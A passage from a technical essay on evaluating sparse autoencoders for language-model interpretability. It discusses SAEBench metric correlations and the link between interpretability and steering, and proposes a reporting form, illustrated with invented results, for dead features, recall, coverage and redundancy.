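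Another analysis ranked 246 SAEs from SAEBench within each model and width, then multiplied each SAE's ranks for loss recovered and automated interpretability. This product had a correlation of 0.46 with results on a test of removing an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier. Loss recovered alone had a correlation of 0.97 with results on a test of changing one fact about a city or person without changing others. A composite that predicts one use well may therefore be a poor choice for another. Ranks also only compare SAEs with each other, so the top-ranked SAE may still be poor.

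Loss recovered and automated interpretability were negatively correlated, at −0.66 overall and −0.88 among SAEs with 4,096 features. Choosing a small SAE by its interpretability score alone would therefore usually result in worse reconstruction.

SAEBench does not combine its measures into a single score. Karvonen and colleagues argue that users have different priorities and that the measures differ in scale and noise, so any weights would be arbitrary. In their results, automated interpretability and loss recovered generally improved as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while absorption got worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A weighted average could therefore rise or fall depending on the weights, and could hide the worsening absorption.

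### Interpretability and steering

Usefulness for steering could serve as a check on an interpretability score. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five types on three language models, at six levels of L0, and compared each SAE's mean automated interpretability score with its steering score.

A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 for containing the intended concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent text that follows the instruction but lacks the concept scores 0. An arithmetic mean would give it 1.33.

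Across all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. There were few ties, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but not clearly different from zero at an L0 of 160 or more. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the overall correlation fell to about zero.

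An interpretability score is therefore a weak guide to steering. A good steering score does not rule out narrow features, because steering adds a feature's decoder direction regardless of when the feature would normally fire. A feature that detects a tenth of a concept's cases can steer as well as one that detects them all if both have the same decoder direction. A steering test is worth including when the features will be used for steering, but it cannot replace a test of recall.

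### A reporting form

No single number serves every purpose, so a short form with separate entries is safer. The form below uses invented results to compare an SAE with 10,000 features before and after a change in training.

| Entry | Before | After | Details to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 64 | 64 | Activation threshold |
| Dead features | 500 | 3,000 | Sample size and cut-off |
| Mean score, live features | 0.60 | 0.75 | Features excluded and why |
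| Mean score, dead features at zero | 0.57 | 0.53 | Chance level |
| Rare band (below 0.01%): features, mean score | 2,000, 0.65 | 5,000, 0.80 | Fixed limits of the band |
| Medium band (0.01% to 10%) | 7,400, 0.59 | 1,950, 0.63 | Fixed limits of the band |
| Dense band (above 10%) | 100, 0.35 | 50, 0.35 | Fixed limits of the band |
| Mean precision | 0.80 | 0.95 | Who chose the concepts, and when |
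| Mean recall on hard cases | 0.70 | 0.25 | Source of the cases, same for both versions |
| Coverage of 1,000 concepts | 0.40 | 0.15 | List, concept frequencies, F1 threshold |
| Full R² | 0.85 | 0.84 | Centring and rescaling of activations |
| R² from passing features | 0.30 | 0.08 | Precision and recall thresholds, decoder refitted or not |
| Redundant features | 5% | 20% | Similarity cut-off, treatment of dead features |

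If a paper reported only precision, full R² and the mean over live features, the change would look like a clear success. The other entries show that the features have become rarer and miss more of their cases, and that detectors with good precision and recall now explain much less of the variance.

Results can depend heavily on the details in the last column. Zhang and Wang found that almost every feature in every type of SAE fired at least once in a sample of about 122,000 tokens. When they instead counted features as dead if they fired on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens, the dead share was up to about 80% for some types. Dead features can also distort measures of redundancy, since many keep decoder directions close to their random starting values and may resemble one another by accident. In JumpReLU SAEs, about half of the apparently redundant pairs that Zhang and Wang compared involved a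 dead feature.

### Objections

These measures don't penalize a faithful detector of a rare concept merely for firing rarely. The rare-disease detector from the first section would have perfect precision and recall, but it could look dead in a small sample. Before scoring such a feature as zero, evaluators should collect inputs that contain the rare concept and check whether the feature fires on them. They should also report coverage separately for common and rare concepts, because R² from passing features gives rare concepts almost no weight.

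Recall and coverage need a list of concepts, and any list will be incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's features. But comparing two SAEs requires only that the list be the same for both and that nobody chose it to suit either of them. A random sample of 200 concepts from a long list gives an estimate of coverage of that list with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The estimate does not apply to concepts missing from the list, but the sensitivity test can partly substitute for it there.

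The compute and labelling required are smaller obstacles than they may seem. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs in 150 to 200 GPU-hours, or roughly 15 to 20 minutes each, by scoring 80 features per SAE with a small language model. Labelling 200 texts for each of 200 concepts would take 40,000 judgements, but researchers could reuse the labels for every SAE trained on any model that reads text, because the labels describe the texts rather than the features.

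Estimating R² from passing features requires testing many features in each SAE, but researchers can start with those that contribute most. In Zhang and Wang's median SAE, 27% of the features accounted for 90% of total activation, which would be about 4,400 features in a dictionary of 16,384. Counting all untested features as failures would give a cautious estimate, but not a strict lower bound, because decoder directions overlap.

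The hardest objection is that researchers can optimise against any published measure. Someone could train 1,000 detectors for the 1,000 concepts on a public list and fill the rest of the dictionary with features that detect word pairs. Coverage of the list would be excellent, but R² from passing features would rise only by the variance those 1,000 concepts explain. Raising it further would require good detectors for more of what the model represents, unless massive activations dominate the variance or the thresholds are too lenient.

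Fixing the thresholds in advance, keeping part of the concept list private and replacing that part regularly would make this kind of optimisation harder. Authors should also state which measures they used for training or choosing settings, because improvement in those measures is weaker evidence than improvement in the others.
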